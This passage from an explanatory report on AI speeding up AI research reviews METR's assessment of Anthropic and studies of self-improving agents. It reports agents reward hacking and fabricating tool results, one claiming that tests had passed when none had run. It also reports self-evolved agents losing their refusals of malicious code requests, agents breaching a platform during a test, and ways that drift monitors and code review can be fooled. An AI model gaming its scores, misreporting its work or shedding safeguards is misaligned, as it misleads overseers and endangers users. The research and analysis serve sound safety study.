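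METR still thinks that AI probably sped up these programmers, but AI has become so useful that the experiment no longer attracts a representative sample. Programmers who expect an agent to finish a task in minutes have little reason to submit it to a study that might make them do it without AI. The speed-up could be much larger for the people and tasks missing from the study, and METR is changing the study's design.

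Surveys are easier to run but less reliable. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers, summarised in METR's *Featured Research*, the median worker thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR gives reasons to be sceptical of gains that large. These surveys matter for the economics because the 9% estimate above relies on the same kind of evidence.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

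METR had already criticised Anthropic's use of such evidence. In May 2026 it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey of how staff used the model had too small a sample, and its questions were too coarse. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all the research itself.

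Anthropic then gave METR much greater access. METR's staff examined the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their assessment on 5 November. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the report at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says they had benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys, and about 15 interviews.

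METR's main conclusion is that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The benchmark evidence alone gives an estimate of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That estimate uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the details of which aren't public. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that Anthropic's version contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch's, which would make it more relevant to a feedback loop in AI research.

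Most of METR's team had not assumed they would see a result like this. METR wrote in its summary, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that a marked acceleration would normally be surprising. Progress gets harder and depends on ever more computing power, so something else would have to grow remarkably fast to compensate.

#### How much of it AI caused

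METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, though it calls this number very uncertain, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute did not grow faster than before, which rules out the most obvious alternative explanation.

This argument works partly by ruling out other causes, so it is weaker if it has missed any. Anthropic's researchers might have had several good ideas in the same year, for example. METR believes that other causes played a large part in late 2025, and Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in its Mythos model to human research. According to METR, AI's share grew during 2026.

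The interviews and surveys are consistent with a doubling, but are poor evidence for it. In informal polls on the messaging service Slack, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because making employees more productive doesn't speed up the whole company to the same degree.

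The poll results and METR's estimate could both be right because of bottlenecks. If a twelvefold speed-up applied to 55% of the work and the rest took as long as before, the company would move about twice as fast. The staff could also have exaggerated the speed-up by a factor of three, with the smaller speed-up applying to more of the work.

METR heard that Anthropic's research is faster mainly because AI assists people, not because AI contributes entirely by itself, though METR saw some signs that this will soon change. The present doubling therefore comes from a process that involves people at most stages. It also combines the effects of better models and better tools for using them, so it can't show how fast a scaffold loop would run with the model fixed.

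#### Reasons the figure could be wrong

The index covers tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is concerned progress may have been slower on "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. An earlier result listed in METR's *Notes* shows that the difference can be large. Recent agents' patches often passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, but the projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of those that passed.

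The starting rate matters just as much. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow between 2023 and 2025, a return to normal would look like an acceleration. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, provides some evidence that progress was not unusually slow, at least for the industry as a whole. It found that progress on several measures had already sped up in 2024, around the time companies released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Most of METR's comparison period came after that speed-up. Epoch gives the same warning as METR about tasks that are hard to check.

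METR's estimate could also be too low. Some of the growth rates it examined had risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes understated gains in practical usefulness.

Even if the rate of progress has doubled, that alone is not a self-sustaining acceleration. A company whose agents double its rate of progress once would have looked the same to METR in October 2026 as one whose agents double it every year. To tell them apart, METR would have to know whether the gains from AI keep outpacing the growing difficulty of the research. Cunningham and colleagues thought AI had not met that condition.

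METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. This is its best evidence on whether the gains speed up further gains, and it concludes that there is a significant risk of a still faster acceleration. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and it says it isn't confident in its current view.

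#### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions and disclose how much they depended on redacted material. METR says the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

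Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the material was commercially sensitive and that publishing it could give others a roadmap for going faster. That is a reasonable concern, since a list of what speeds up AI research would help every other developer. But the redactions also prevent outsiders from examining the evidence on bottlenecks, which would do most to settle whether the acceleration can continue.

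Readers have some reason to trust METR's judgement. It takes no payment from AI companies for this work, although they give it free access to models. McCandlish said many of its conclusions match his own. However, METR's staff disagreed among themselves, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine the evidence.

### Whether Anthropic had found the opposite

In September 2026, weeks before METR's assessment, Anthropic concluded that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of its rate of progress. Anthropic and METR were measuring different things, so their findings do not necessarily contradict each other.

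The estimates differ partly because they cover different models. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (a report it publishes with a new model) put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7. METR explained that its figure of 1.9 is higher because it had data on newer models that Anthropic had not released. The confidence interval around 1.9 includes both other figures, so the three estimates are compatible.

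The larger difference is in what counts. METR's doubling is the total change in the rate of progress, whatever its cause, while Anthropic's finding concerned only the part that AI caused. METR's own numbers make it possible to separate them. If the rate rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8:

| Total rate, compared with before | Increase caused by AI, at 80% | Rate with AI's contribution alone |
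|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.24 | 1.24 |
| 2.0 | 0.80 | 1.80 |
| 3.0 | 1.60 | 2.60 |

On METR's central estimate, AI alone had still not doubled Anthropic's rate of progress. Anthropic's finding also required the effect to be sustained. If other causes produced much of the speedup in late 2025 and AI's share has grown since, AI's largest effect is only months old. Both conclusions could be correct.

The agreement is fragile, however, because METR's range extends well past the point at which AI alone would have doubled the rate. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, that point is a total speedup of 2.25. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the assessment shows that Anthropic has probably already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. McCandlish has promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of its speed and where it stands against that policy.

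## How errors and unsafe behaviour carry over

A loop that passes improvements from one version to the next also passes on mistakes, and faster research lets a mistake reach more versions before anyone notices it. A bad change usually survives the same way whether the AI improves programming tools or models. It scores well on a test, the next version starts from it, and later changes come to depend on it.

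### A worked example with a faulty test

Suppose an agent rewrites its scaffold and tries each version on 20 programming tasks. Fifteen of the tasks have sound tests, but the tests for the other five pass any program that finishes without printing an error message, even if it doesn't work.

The agent's first edit hides error messages. Three broken programs now pass the faulty tests, but the agent also misses an error it used to fix, so it fails a task it used to solve. Its second edit makes it stop debugging as soon as it sees no messages, which leaves time to solve two harder tasks. The loop keeps both edits because each one raises the number of passes:

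| Version of the agent | Tasks passed | Tasks really solved |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 | 12 |
| First edit | 14 | 11 |
| Both edits | 16 | 13 |
| Second edit only | 10 | 10 |

The last row shows the result when an engineer finds and removes the first edit. The messages return, and the agent, which now debugs until they stop, runs out of time on harmless warnings. A loop that keeps only improvements would reject this repair, because the agent solves 10 tasks instead of 13 even when the faulty tests are ignored. The engineer has to change both edits together, which gets harder once twenty more edits depend on them.

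The same fault can also get into a model. If the company trains its next model on the 16 programs that passed, three of the training examples will be broken programs that hide their errors. The new model may learn to write such programs, and would then do so even in a scaffold without the fault.

Even a good set of tests misses some faults. If one accepted change in 50 has a fault that the tests miss, a chain of 50 accepted changes has a 64% chance of containing at least one such fault. Srikanth and colleagues warn of another source of error: random variation in AIDE²'s scores could make a worse agent look like the best one so far, and every later edit would then start from it.

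One defence is to score versions on data hidden from the agent, as AIDE² does. Across three runs, about a quarter of the rewrites it tested and rejected had beaten the current agent on the visible scores and lost only on the hidden ones. A loop that used only the visible scores could have kept many of them. Another defence is to keep adding tests, which *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* recommends to limit overfitting.

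### Reward hacking in scaffold loops

The test in the example was faulty by accident, and the agent benefited without trying to. In one experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, however, an agent raised its score by interfering with the measurement.

In very long conversations, the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes made up a tool result instead of running the tool. In one case it wrote that six tests had passed when it had run none. Zhang and colleagues ran the machine for 150 rounds to see whether it could fix this fault. They scored each agent from 0 to 2 on three tasks, according to whether it avoided made-up results and used its tools properly.

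One agent got the full score of 2.0 after only two changes, but it had cheated and still had the problem. Another scored 1.67 and had made real progress, partly by removing imaginary results from the model's output. Because the cheating agent scored higher, the machine would have been more likely to build on it, other things being equal.

Zhang and colleagues could trace the perfect score to a particular edit because the machine's archive records every code change. They had hidden the scoring functions from the agents, and they report that this kind of cheating was more common when the agents could see them, so hiding the functions reduced the cheating but did not prevent it. The experiment shows that a scaffold loop can produce reward hacking, but they describe only one case and give no rates, so how often it happens is unknown from this work.

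AIDE² gives a more encouraging result. Srikanth and colleagues had its agents write faster chip-level routines, a task not used to choose between versions. The agents could see only how fast each routine ran by itself. The researchers then put the routines into the training programs of three small models and measured the speed again. They counted a speedup as false if the routine ran more than 2% faster alone but, during training, crashed or lost over half of that gain.

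| Agent | False speedups, out of 38 cases |
|---|---|
| Starting agent | 55% |
| After 47 rewrite attempts | 39% |
| After 85 rewrite attempts | 32% |
| Human-built production agent | 39% |

The percentages correspond to about 21, 15, 12 and 15 cases. The improvement over the starting agent is substantial, but the three-case gap between the final agent and the human-built one could easily be chance. Srikanth and colleagues, who work for the company that makes AIDE², could not identify which rewrites caused the decline. One possible cause is a line the loop added to every coding prompt, telling the model that hidden data would decide its score.

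This measure also covers more than cheating. A routine can be fast by itself without any cheating and still be slow in a training program, for instance because the program uses data of a different size. Some of the decline may therefore come from better engineering. A false speedup harms a company that wants faster training, whether or not it came from cheating.

The test follows the design of *SpecBench* (2026), which compares results a coding agent can see with results it can't. According to Srikanth and colleagues, *SpecBench* found a wider gap on longer and more complex tasks. If so, a result from short kernel tasks may understate the gap for an agent that works alone for days. AIDE² also didn't select for honest results, so a later rewrite could reverse the trend.

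### Where self-improving agents became less safe

Besides reward hacking, which affects the quality of the work, an agent may become more willing to do harm as it gets better at its work. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) looked for this after changes to an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow (the order in which it carries out the steps of a task). Only changes to the model alter the weights, since the other three are parts of the scaffold.

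| What changed | Safety test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Several sets of harmful requests and risky tasks | Safer in every model | Less safe in every model |
| Memory | 160 requests for malicious code | 99.4% refused | 54.4% refused |
| Tools | 25 pairs of tasks that invite insecure code | No measurement | 65.5% unsafe |
| Workflow | The same 160 requests | 36.3% refused | 5.6% refused |

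#### Model

Shao and colleagues compared models before and after training on tasks the models had generated themselves. In one method, Absolute-Zero, a model alternates between inventing coding puzzles and solving them, and a program checks the answers. All four Absolute-Zero models became less safe, as did a larger model trained with a method called AgentGen.

The researchers also repeated the Absolute-Zero training for 200 steps, testing the model every ten, and found that safety declined gradually. An extra round of safety training raised one model's rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original rate.

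Two of these models were base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, so their results are weak evidence of how well a finished product would keep its refusals. AgentGen's starting model had already had that training, and it became less safe too.

#### Memory

A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on ordinary software problems for three rounds and saved strategies from its attempts. When Shao and colleagues added these strategies to its prompt and asked it for malicious code, its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests for which it produced successful malicious code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The model was the same with and without the strategies.

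The strategies may not be the only cause of the drop in refusals. The first test used a one-sentence prompt, while the second used a much longer one that encouraged the agent to use its past successes to complete the task. The researchers did not test an equally long prompt of irrelevant text for comparison. When they added an instruction to treat the memories only as reference, refusals recovered to 66.9%, so the way a scaffold presents a memory clearly affects refusals.

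In another experiment, the researchers gave seven models invented records of past successes and failures in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. No model behaved unsafely without the records, but with them several leading models made inappropriate decisions in more than 60% of cases by copying actions that had succeeded in the records. One medical agent reassured a user with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing.

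The researchers wrote those records to be misleading, so the rates don't show how often an agent would collect such memories by itself. They also let one customer-service agent build up its own memories over 100 rounds. It behaved normally until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it was offering refunds whether or not they made sense.

#### Tools

Each agent first did a harmless task that might lead it to write a tool, and then a similar task with a security risk. For example, an agent might write a program to unpack compressed files and then use that program on a file from an untrusted source. Across eight models, the second task went wrong in 65.5% of cases on average, ranging from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o.

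The experiment has no rate from before self-improvement to compare with this one. An agent that wrote new code for every task might make just as many mistakes, in which case keeping the tool added no risk. The experiment therefore shows that agents write and reuse insecure tools, but not that self-improvement made them less secure.

#### Workflow

Shao and colleagues used AFlow, a program that searches for better workflows, to improve an agent's score on programming exercises. The winning workflow made three attempts at each exercise instead of one and used a model to combine or choose among them. With this workflow, the agent refused 5.6% of requests for malicious code, down from 36.3%.

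Most of this drop may occur because the agent refuses only if all three attempts are refusals. If each attempt had a 36.3% chance of being a refusal and the attempts were independent, the agent would refuse 0.363³, or 4.8%, of the time, close to the observed 5.6%. But attempts at the same request probably aren't independent, and Shao and colleagues also found that the final step favoured more detailed answers, which were sometimes more harmful.

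The Darwin Gödel Machine made a similar change to itself when it began to generate several solutions and pick the best. Zhang and colleagues reported no harmful behaviour in its agents, but the scores that guided it measured coding ability and did not track refusals. A scaffold loop can therefore adopt an edit because it raises a coding score, without measuring its effect on safety.

#### Whether the rates can be compared

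The memory and workflow experiments used the same requests but different models, and the model in the memory experiment refused almost everything at the start. Refusals fell by 45 percentage points after the memory change and by 31 after the workflow change. In relative terms, the drop was larger after the workflow change, at 85% compared with 45%. Because the models differed, neither comparison shows which kind of change is more dangerous.

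The tool experiment measured insecure work on ordinary requests, so its 65.5% is on a different scale. To compare the risks, researchers would have to start with one model, change its weights, memory, tools and workflow separately, and give every version the same tests. They would also have to match the changes by how much each improved the agent's work, since a large change to a scaffold may do more harm than a small change to the weights.

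The experiments show that frozen weights don't guarantee stable behaviour. Qwen3-Coder-480B refused 99.4% of malicious requests, but an agent built on it refused about half, so a company that tested only the model would have missed the agent's lower refusal rate.

### Failures particular to weights

A model uses the same weights for many tasks. When training adjusts them to improve one ability, it can damage another that the new examples don't cover. This is called forgetting, and it is why SEAL got worse at earlier tasks.

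Shao and colleagues found a similar safety problem in SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer by practising on increasingly hard tasks. Before this training, the agent refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal information. Afterwards, it carried out such instructions and clicked on the sites. The training had also made it better at using a computer, so a general loss of skill does not explain the change.

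Refusals can change even when the training data is harmless. Shao and colleagues found no explicitly unsafe material in the self-generated data that made their other models less safe. Their suggested explanation is that developers add safety late in training, so it may be shallow and easy to erode. Removing harmful examples would therefore not be enough, and developers might also have to include examples of refusals in each round of training.

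#### Labels that get worse

When a model grades its own training examples, random errors do limited damage because they partly cancel out during training, but systematic errors don't cancel out because they all skew the grades in the same direction.

Suppose a model grades 1,000 solutions for training its successor and always accepts a certain invalid step in a proof. If 30 solutions contain the step, the successor trains on 30 examples that treat it as valid. The successor may then use the step more often, so that 60 of the next 1,000 solutions contain it. If it has also learned to accept the step when grading, it passes all 60 on to the next model, and the grades don't reveal the error.

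An outside check, such as a program that verifies proofs, would break this cycle. Absolute-Zero has one, as it runs code to check its answers. Its models still became less safe, because checking that code is correct doesn't test whether the model refuses harmful requests.

Self-generated data can also lose rare cases. *From Vanishing Gradients to Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a survey of influential papers, lists this as a documented effect of repeatedly training on synthetic data. If one in 1,000 of the texts a model writes is of a certain kind, a sample of 1,000 texts has a 37% chance of containing none of that kind. A successor trained on such a sample has no examples of that kind to learn from, and may never write one for its own successor. Adding original data to each round can bring the rare cases back, if the company still has the data and knows to use it.

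### Failures particular to tools

A faulty tool can cause harm whenever an agent uses it, even if the model itself is as capable and careful as before. The harm may begin only when the agent uses the tool in a new setting. In one case that Shao and colleagues examined, an agent wrote a tool to remove personal details such as names and phone numbers from customer records. The agent later used it on medical records, where the tool left in ages and postal codes that could help identify patients.

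In the 25 pairs of tasks, the agents wrote an insecure tool in 34.5% of cases on average. In another 31%, the tool was sound but the agents used it unsafely, usually by leaving out a check that the new situation required. Nearly half of the failures would therefore have happened even with a library of carefully tested tools.

Agents can also take in faulty code from other people. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, producing 371 samples, and asked agents to turn them into tools. The most cautious model refused only 7.28% of them. When told to assess each project's safety first, it refused 69.0%. The model was therefore able to recognise most of the dangerous code it had first accepted, but even with the safety instruction it still accepted almost a third of the samples.

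#### One faulty tool, many models

The most serious difference between tools and weights may be how many systems can share a fault. A company uses the same development software to build many models, including models that don't descend from one another. Suppose its evaluation suite crashes on a certain kind of question and records the crash as a correct answer. Every model the company tests then gets the same undeserved points, so comparing the models wouldn't reveal the fault.

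AIDE² repaired a milder fault of this kind, a scoring program that crashed. The fault would have affected any agent that hit the error on that task, however good the rest of its solution was. An agent that gained points from such a fault would have no reason to fix it, and a loop that selected by score would tend to preserve it.

The inherited errors differ in their reach and in what remains after someone fixes the source:

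| Where the fault is | What inherits it | What remains after a fix |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Later versions of that agent, and other agents that copy the tool | Later edits that depend on the fault |
| Development software | Every model the company trains or selects with it | Models it has already affected |
| Weights | Successors that learn from the model's answers or grades | Successors already trained on them |

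A fault in a scaffold is often the easiest kind to contain, but it can spread to models. If engineers adopt an agent's faulty debugging tool for the company's training code, the fault can affect every model they train with that code, and deleting the tool will no longer undo the damage.

### Measuring drift as it happens

Small changes can add up even if each one looks acceptable. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tried to catch this in *SAHOO* by comparing every revision with the starting point instead of the previous revision. If ten revisions each moved a system slightly in the same direction, each might look acceptable next to the one before, but comparing the last with the starting point could show the total change.

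The experiment was a simplified version of self-improvement. A small model, Qwen3-8B, answered a question, received feedback on the answer and revised it, up to 20 times. Neither the weights nor the scaffold changed, so only the answer carried over from one cycle to the next.

The system, also called SAHOO, has three safeguards. It checks explicit rules, such as a ban on invented facts, and estimates the risk that the next revision will undo earlier gains. It also calculates a Goal Drift Index, which combines four measures of how far the answers have moved from the first one:

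drift = 0.38 × meaning + 0.29 × distribution + 0.21 × structure + 0.12 × wording

Structure covers features such as length and layout, and distribution compares the recent answers as a group with the original ones. The researchers chose the weightings so that the index would match people's judgements of drift on a small set of examples. They set the system to stop revising if the index passes 0.44.

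| Task | Quality at start | Quality at end | Average drift | Broken rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

Sahoo and colleagues conclude that a system can improve while staying aligned. They found that most of the easy gains came in the first few cycles, and they suggest stopping after five to seven. They assume that the model would have drifted much further without the safeguards, but they never ran it that way, so the experiment can't show that the safeguards kept drift low.

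The paper's results are also hard to interpret because its figures are inconsistent. It reports that answers settled on 173 of 189 tasks, but gives this share as both 27.5% and 91.5%. The correct percentage is 91.5%, yet a caption repeats the claim that most tasks never settled.

More seriously, the index measures change, not harm. The drift score rises when a model corrects a wrong one-line answer by adding several lines of working, but may be very low when a model changes "unsafe" to "safe" in a long answer. In the truthfulness results, the explicit rule against inventing facts caught 91 violations, even though average drift stayed well below the threshold.

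Explicit rules work best where people can say exactly what they want, as in programming and mathematics. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that many ethical requirements are hard to write down, that truthfulness often needs human judges, and that a system designed to evade the index might succeed. If the starting model is already misaligned, the index rewards it for staying misaligned.

An automated measure becomes even less reliable if a loop uses it to choose between versions. Among many candidates with low drift scores, some will score low because the index can't detect what is wrong with them. The loop would keep those versions for the same reason the agent in the worked example kept its hidden error messages.

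## Inspecting, reversing and containing the changes

A drift score substitutes for inspecting the change itself. People can usually read a scaffold edit, because prompts, tools and control logic are text. Version-control software keeps every earlier copy and marks the lines that differ. An engineer can see, for example, that an agent added eleven lines to its file tool, and can run the tool with and without them.

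A weight update is harder to inspect than a code change. Training changes a huge number of values by small amounts, so comparing the old and new weights reveals very little about what the model learned. Engineers have to test the new model, and they find only the behaviour they think to test for.

### What reading a change can miss

*TransHarness* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) improves scaffolds by adding short rules, each with a trigger and written guidance. One draft rule required the agent to run the existing tests before finishing and fix any failures. The rule's wording showed that the agent would alter code that its own change hadn't broken, so the system's review step narrowed the rule.

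Such reviews seem to matter. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the original scaffold scored 73.2%. Adding seven reviewed rules raised that to 76.4%, while a separately built set of 14 unreviewed rules lowered it to 67.3%.

Other faults show up only in use. Xia and colleagues kept the triggers and topics of the reviewed rules but replaced advice to recheck the evidence with a fixed correction. The score fell to 65.5%, though an engineer would probably think both versions were sensible advice. ELITE chose between edits by reading their code, but it also needed scripts that ran the agent.

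Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *VERSE*, prove a limit on what reading can achieve. Suppose a tool call has failed because of either a timeout or wrong arguments, and each cause needs a different repair. Write λ (lambda) for the probability that it was a timeout. If people or models only reread the existing records, then

chance of choosing the wrong repair ≥ λ(1 − λ)β₀²

Here β₀ measures how similar the records would look under the two causes, from 0 if they reveal the cause to 1 if they would look the same either way. If the causes are equally likely and β₀ is 0.8, at least 16% of repairs will be wrong, however often anyone rereads the log. Running a test can lower that minimum because it adds new evidence. When the researchers planted faults in recorded runs, a language model reading the records identified the faulty step, or one next to it, only 57.3% of the time.

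In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe a similar problem with their own scoring program. When they ran it on 50 patches they knew were correct, it failed 23 of them because of five faults in the program. Anyone could read the code, but the faults were found only by running it on patches with known answers. People can both read a scaffold edit and test it on its own, which is therefore its practical advantage.

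### More code than people can review

Reading code also takes time, and AI writes it quickly. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it is merged into the shared program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

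The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written. The company's total rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing rose to only 1.5 times. Here is roughly what He and colleagues' percentages mean for every 1,000 pull requests the company used to handle:

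| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 1,000 | 3,100 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 390 | 650 |
| A person approved without comment | 500 | 1,460 |
| No person reviewed | 110 | 990 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that went through with no human review rose about ninefold. AI reviewed many of these, and the share of all pull requests it reviewed rose from 19% to 84%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many as before without comment, which suggests that people were already near the limit of how much they could review carefully.

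The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but their measures would miss slower damage, such as code that is harder to maintain. They would also miss a fault like a grader that accepts wrong answers, because engineers don't reverse a change they believe is working. The evidence also comes from a single company that sells business software, doesn't limit its spending on AI tools and doesn't train frontier models.

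Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied code closer to AI development, from 224 organisations' open-source projects. By June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of the early 2024 rate for AI-assisted code and 46% for code with no detected AI use. Reviewers may therefore be giving less attention to all code, and some of the code with no detected AI use probably came from AI too.

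The evidence from inside the leading laboratories is mostly anecdotal. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no support for the idea that using AI for review removes the difficulty of reviewing the volume of code AI produces. AI-written code may also take longer to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code. A study by He and colleagues found no extra rounds, but AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review.

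These figures describe ordinary software projects, which resemble development software more than scaffolds. A single scaffold loop produces much less to read. In Wang and colleagues' study, agents wrote 51 prompts, tools, notes and other items for their own scaffolds over five runs of six rounds each, or about ten items per run. AIDE² accepted seven rewrites in eight days. One engineer could read all of that, so changes to development software are harder to review, unless a company runs hundreds of scaffold loops at once.

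#### Checking that people understand the code

Bodkin and colleagues propose spot checks in which independent auditors would choose a piece of work and require the people responsible for it to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work.

Suppose a share p of a company's work would fail such an audit. The chance that n random audits catch at least one failure is

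1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance. The method can therefore detect a general loss of understanding, but it could easily miss one badly understood training program. Bodkin and colleagues have not yet tried it at a frontier laboratory.

The people questioned would have to explain how their code is designed and how it behaves, but not what inside a model causes its behaviour, because no one in the industry understands those causes. Even a strict audit would therefore leave the weights unexplained.

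### What remains after restoring an old version

Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy at Tufts University, suggests in Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors* that a better measure of oversight is how long engineers take to notice a problem. That delay also determines how much they will have to undo.

A company can undo either kind of change by restoring an old copy of the tool or model, if it kept one. With a scaffold, an engineer can also usually remove one edit and keep the rest, provided that later edits don't depend on it. Restoring an old model discards everything the new one learned, good and bad, and removing only the bad part usually means training again. Some weight updates are easier to reverse. For example, removing the weights that SIA added would restore the original model exactly.

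A change to a tool is harder to reverse once the tool's output has been used elsewhere. Suppose a faulty debugging tool helps to produce 20,000 of the million examples that a company will use to train its next model. An engineer can restore the old tool in a minute, but the bad examples remain. The company can remove them if it recorded which version of the tool helped to produce each example. Otherwise, it has to recheck all million. If it has already trained the model, it also has to retrain it or test it for damage.

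Bodkin and colleagues warn that flaws which reach a trained model are expensive to fix and may be impossible to detect. The same applies to flaws in a tool that selects models. If a faulty evaluation suite led the company to discard the better of two designs a year ago, repairing the suite won't recover the year spent developing the worse one.

A model can also come to depend on a scaffold. *CoTrace* (2026) describes a system that develops a model and its scaffold together. With an outside scaffold, the original model solved 34.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite, and a version trained on example solutions solved 24.7%. With the scaffold developed alongside it, the trained version solved 35.0%. A company that withdrew that scaffold would be left with a worse model than it started with. This dependence isn't inevitable, since a version trained with reinforcement learning solved 36.7% with the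 outside scaffold.

Sometimes the quickest response is to stop using a model. According to Cybernews, OpenAI quarantined model weights after its agents breached parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. A company can do this when it holds the only copies of the weights, but it can't quarantine a scaffold that other people have downloaded.

### Whether a scaffold advance can spread

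In 2024, a group planning a benchmark for agents that improve other agents argued that scaffold advances might be the more dangerous kind because of what they called an overhang. In their account, an agent is limited by how it organises its thinking, what tools it has, and what its model can do, and relieving one of these limits can suddenly release ability that the other parts already had.

The group argued that an overhang released by a better scaffold would be hard to contain because the advance needs little computing power. Many people could reproduce it and apply it to models that developers had already released. Regulators who had assessed those models at release would have assessed less capable systems. As an example, the group imagined a discovery that helped agents as much as chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason in steps, had helped models. It might turn Llama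 3, which Meta had released for anyone to download, into a competent agent. Many people would then start improving such agents, and nobody would control the process.

At the time this was mostly conjecture. The group had one small demonstration, in which an agent wrote better prompts for a weak model after a lot of human help. They also acknowledged that people had overstated the benefits of scaffolds in the past.

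#### The evidence from 2026

The claim about cost has held up well, and a small group can afford to repeat this work. ELITE's evolution run cost $8. The search in *TransHarness* used 132.7 million tokens, not counting the 300 agent runs it learned from. Wang and colleagues have published the code for VERSE.

There is also good evidence that a new scaffold can get much more out of a released model. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) evolved a scaffold for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small model whose weights anyone can download. The model's score on the Polyglot programming exercises rose from 50.8% to 93.3%, higher than the score they list for OpenAI's GPT-5. This is the sort of jump the 2024 argument predicted, although the exercises are short and a starting score of 50.8% left plenty of room for improvement.

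The results in *TransHarness* look even more striking. With evolved scaffolds, the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beat the public scores of OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on both DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands:

| | DeepSeek, original scaffold | DeepSeek, evolved scaffold | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 73.2% | 76.4% | 74.0% |
| Terminal-Bench | 89.9% | 95.5% | 89.9% |

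But DeepSeek had nearly matched Astra on one benchmark and equalled it on the other before the scaffold evolved. The gains are also uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals of −2.4 to 8.8 points on DeepSWE and −1.1 to 12.4 on Terminal-Bench. And Astra's scores come from simple scaffolds, since nobody evolved one for it. The comparison is better evidence that open-weight models have become strong at coding than that scaffolds can close a large gap.

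#### Moving a scaffold to another model

Xia and colleagues evolved a separate scaffold for each model. An advance would spread faster if people could copy a finished scaffold and attach it to whatever model they had.

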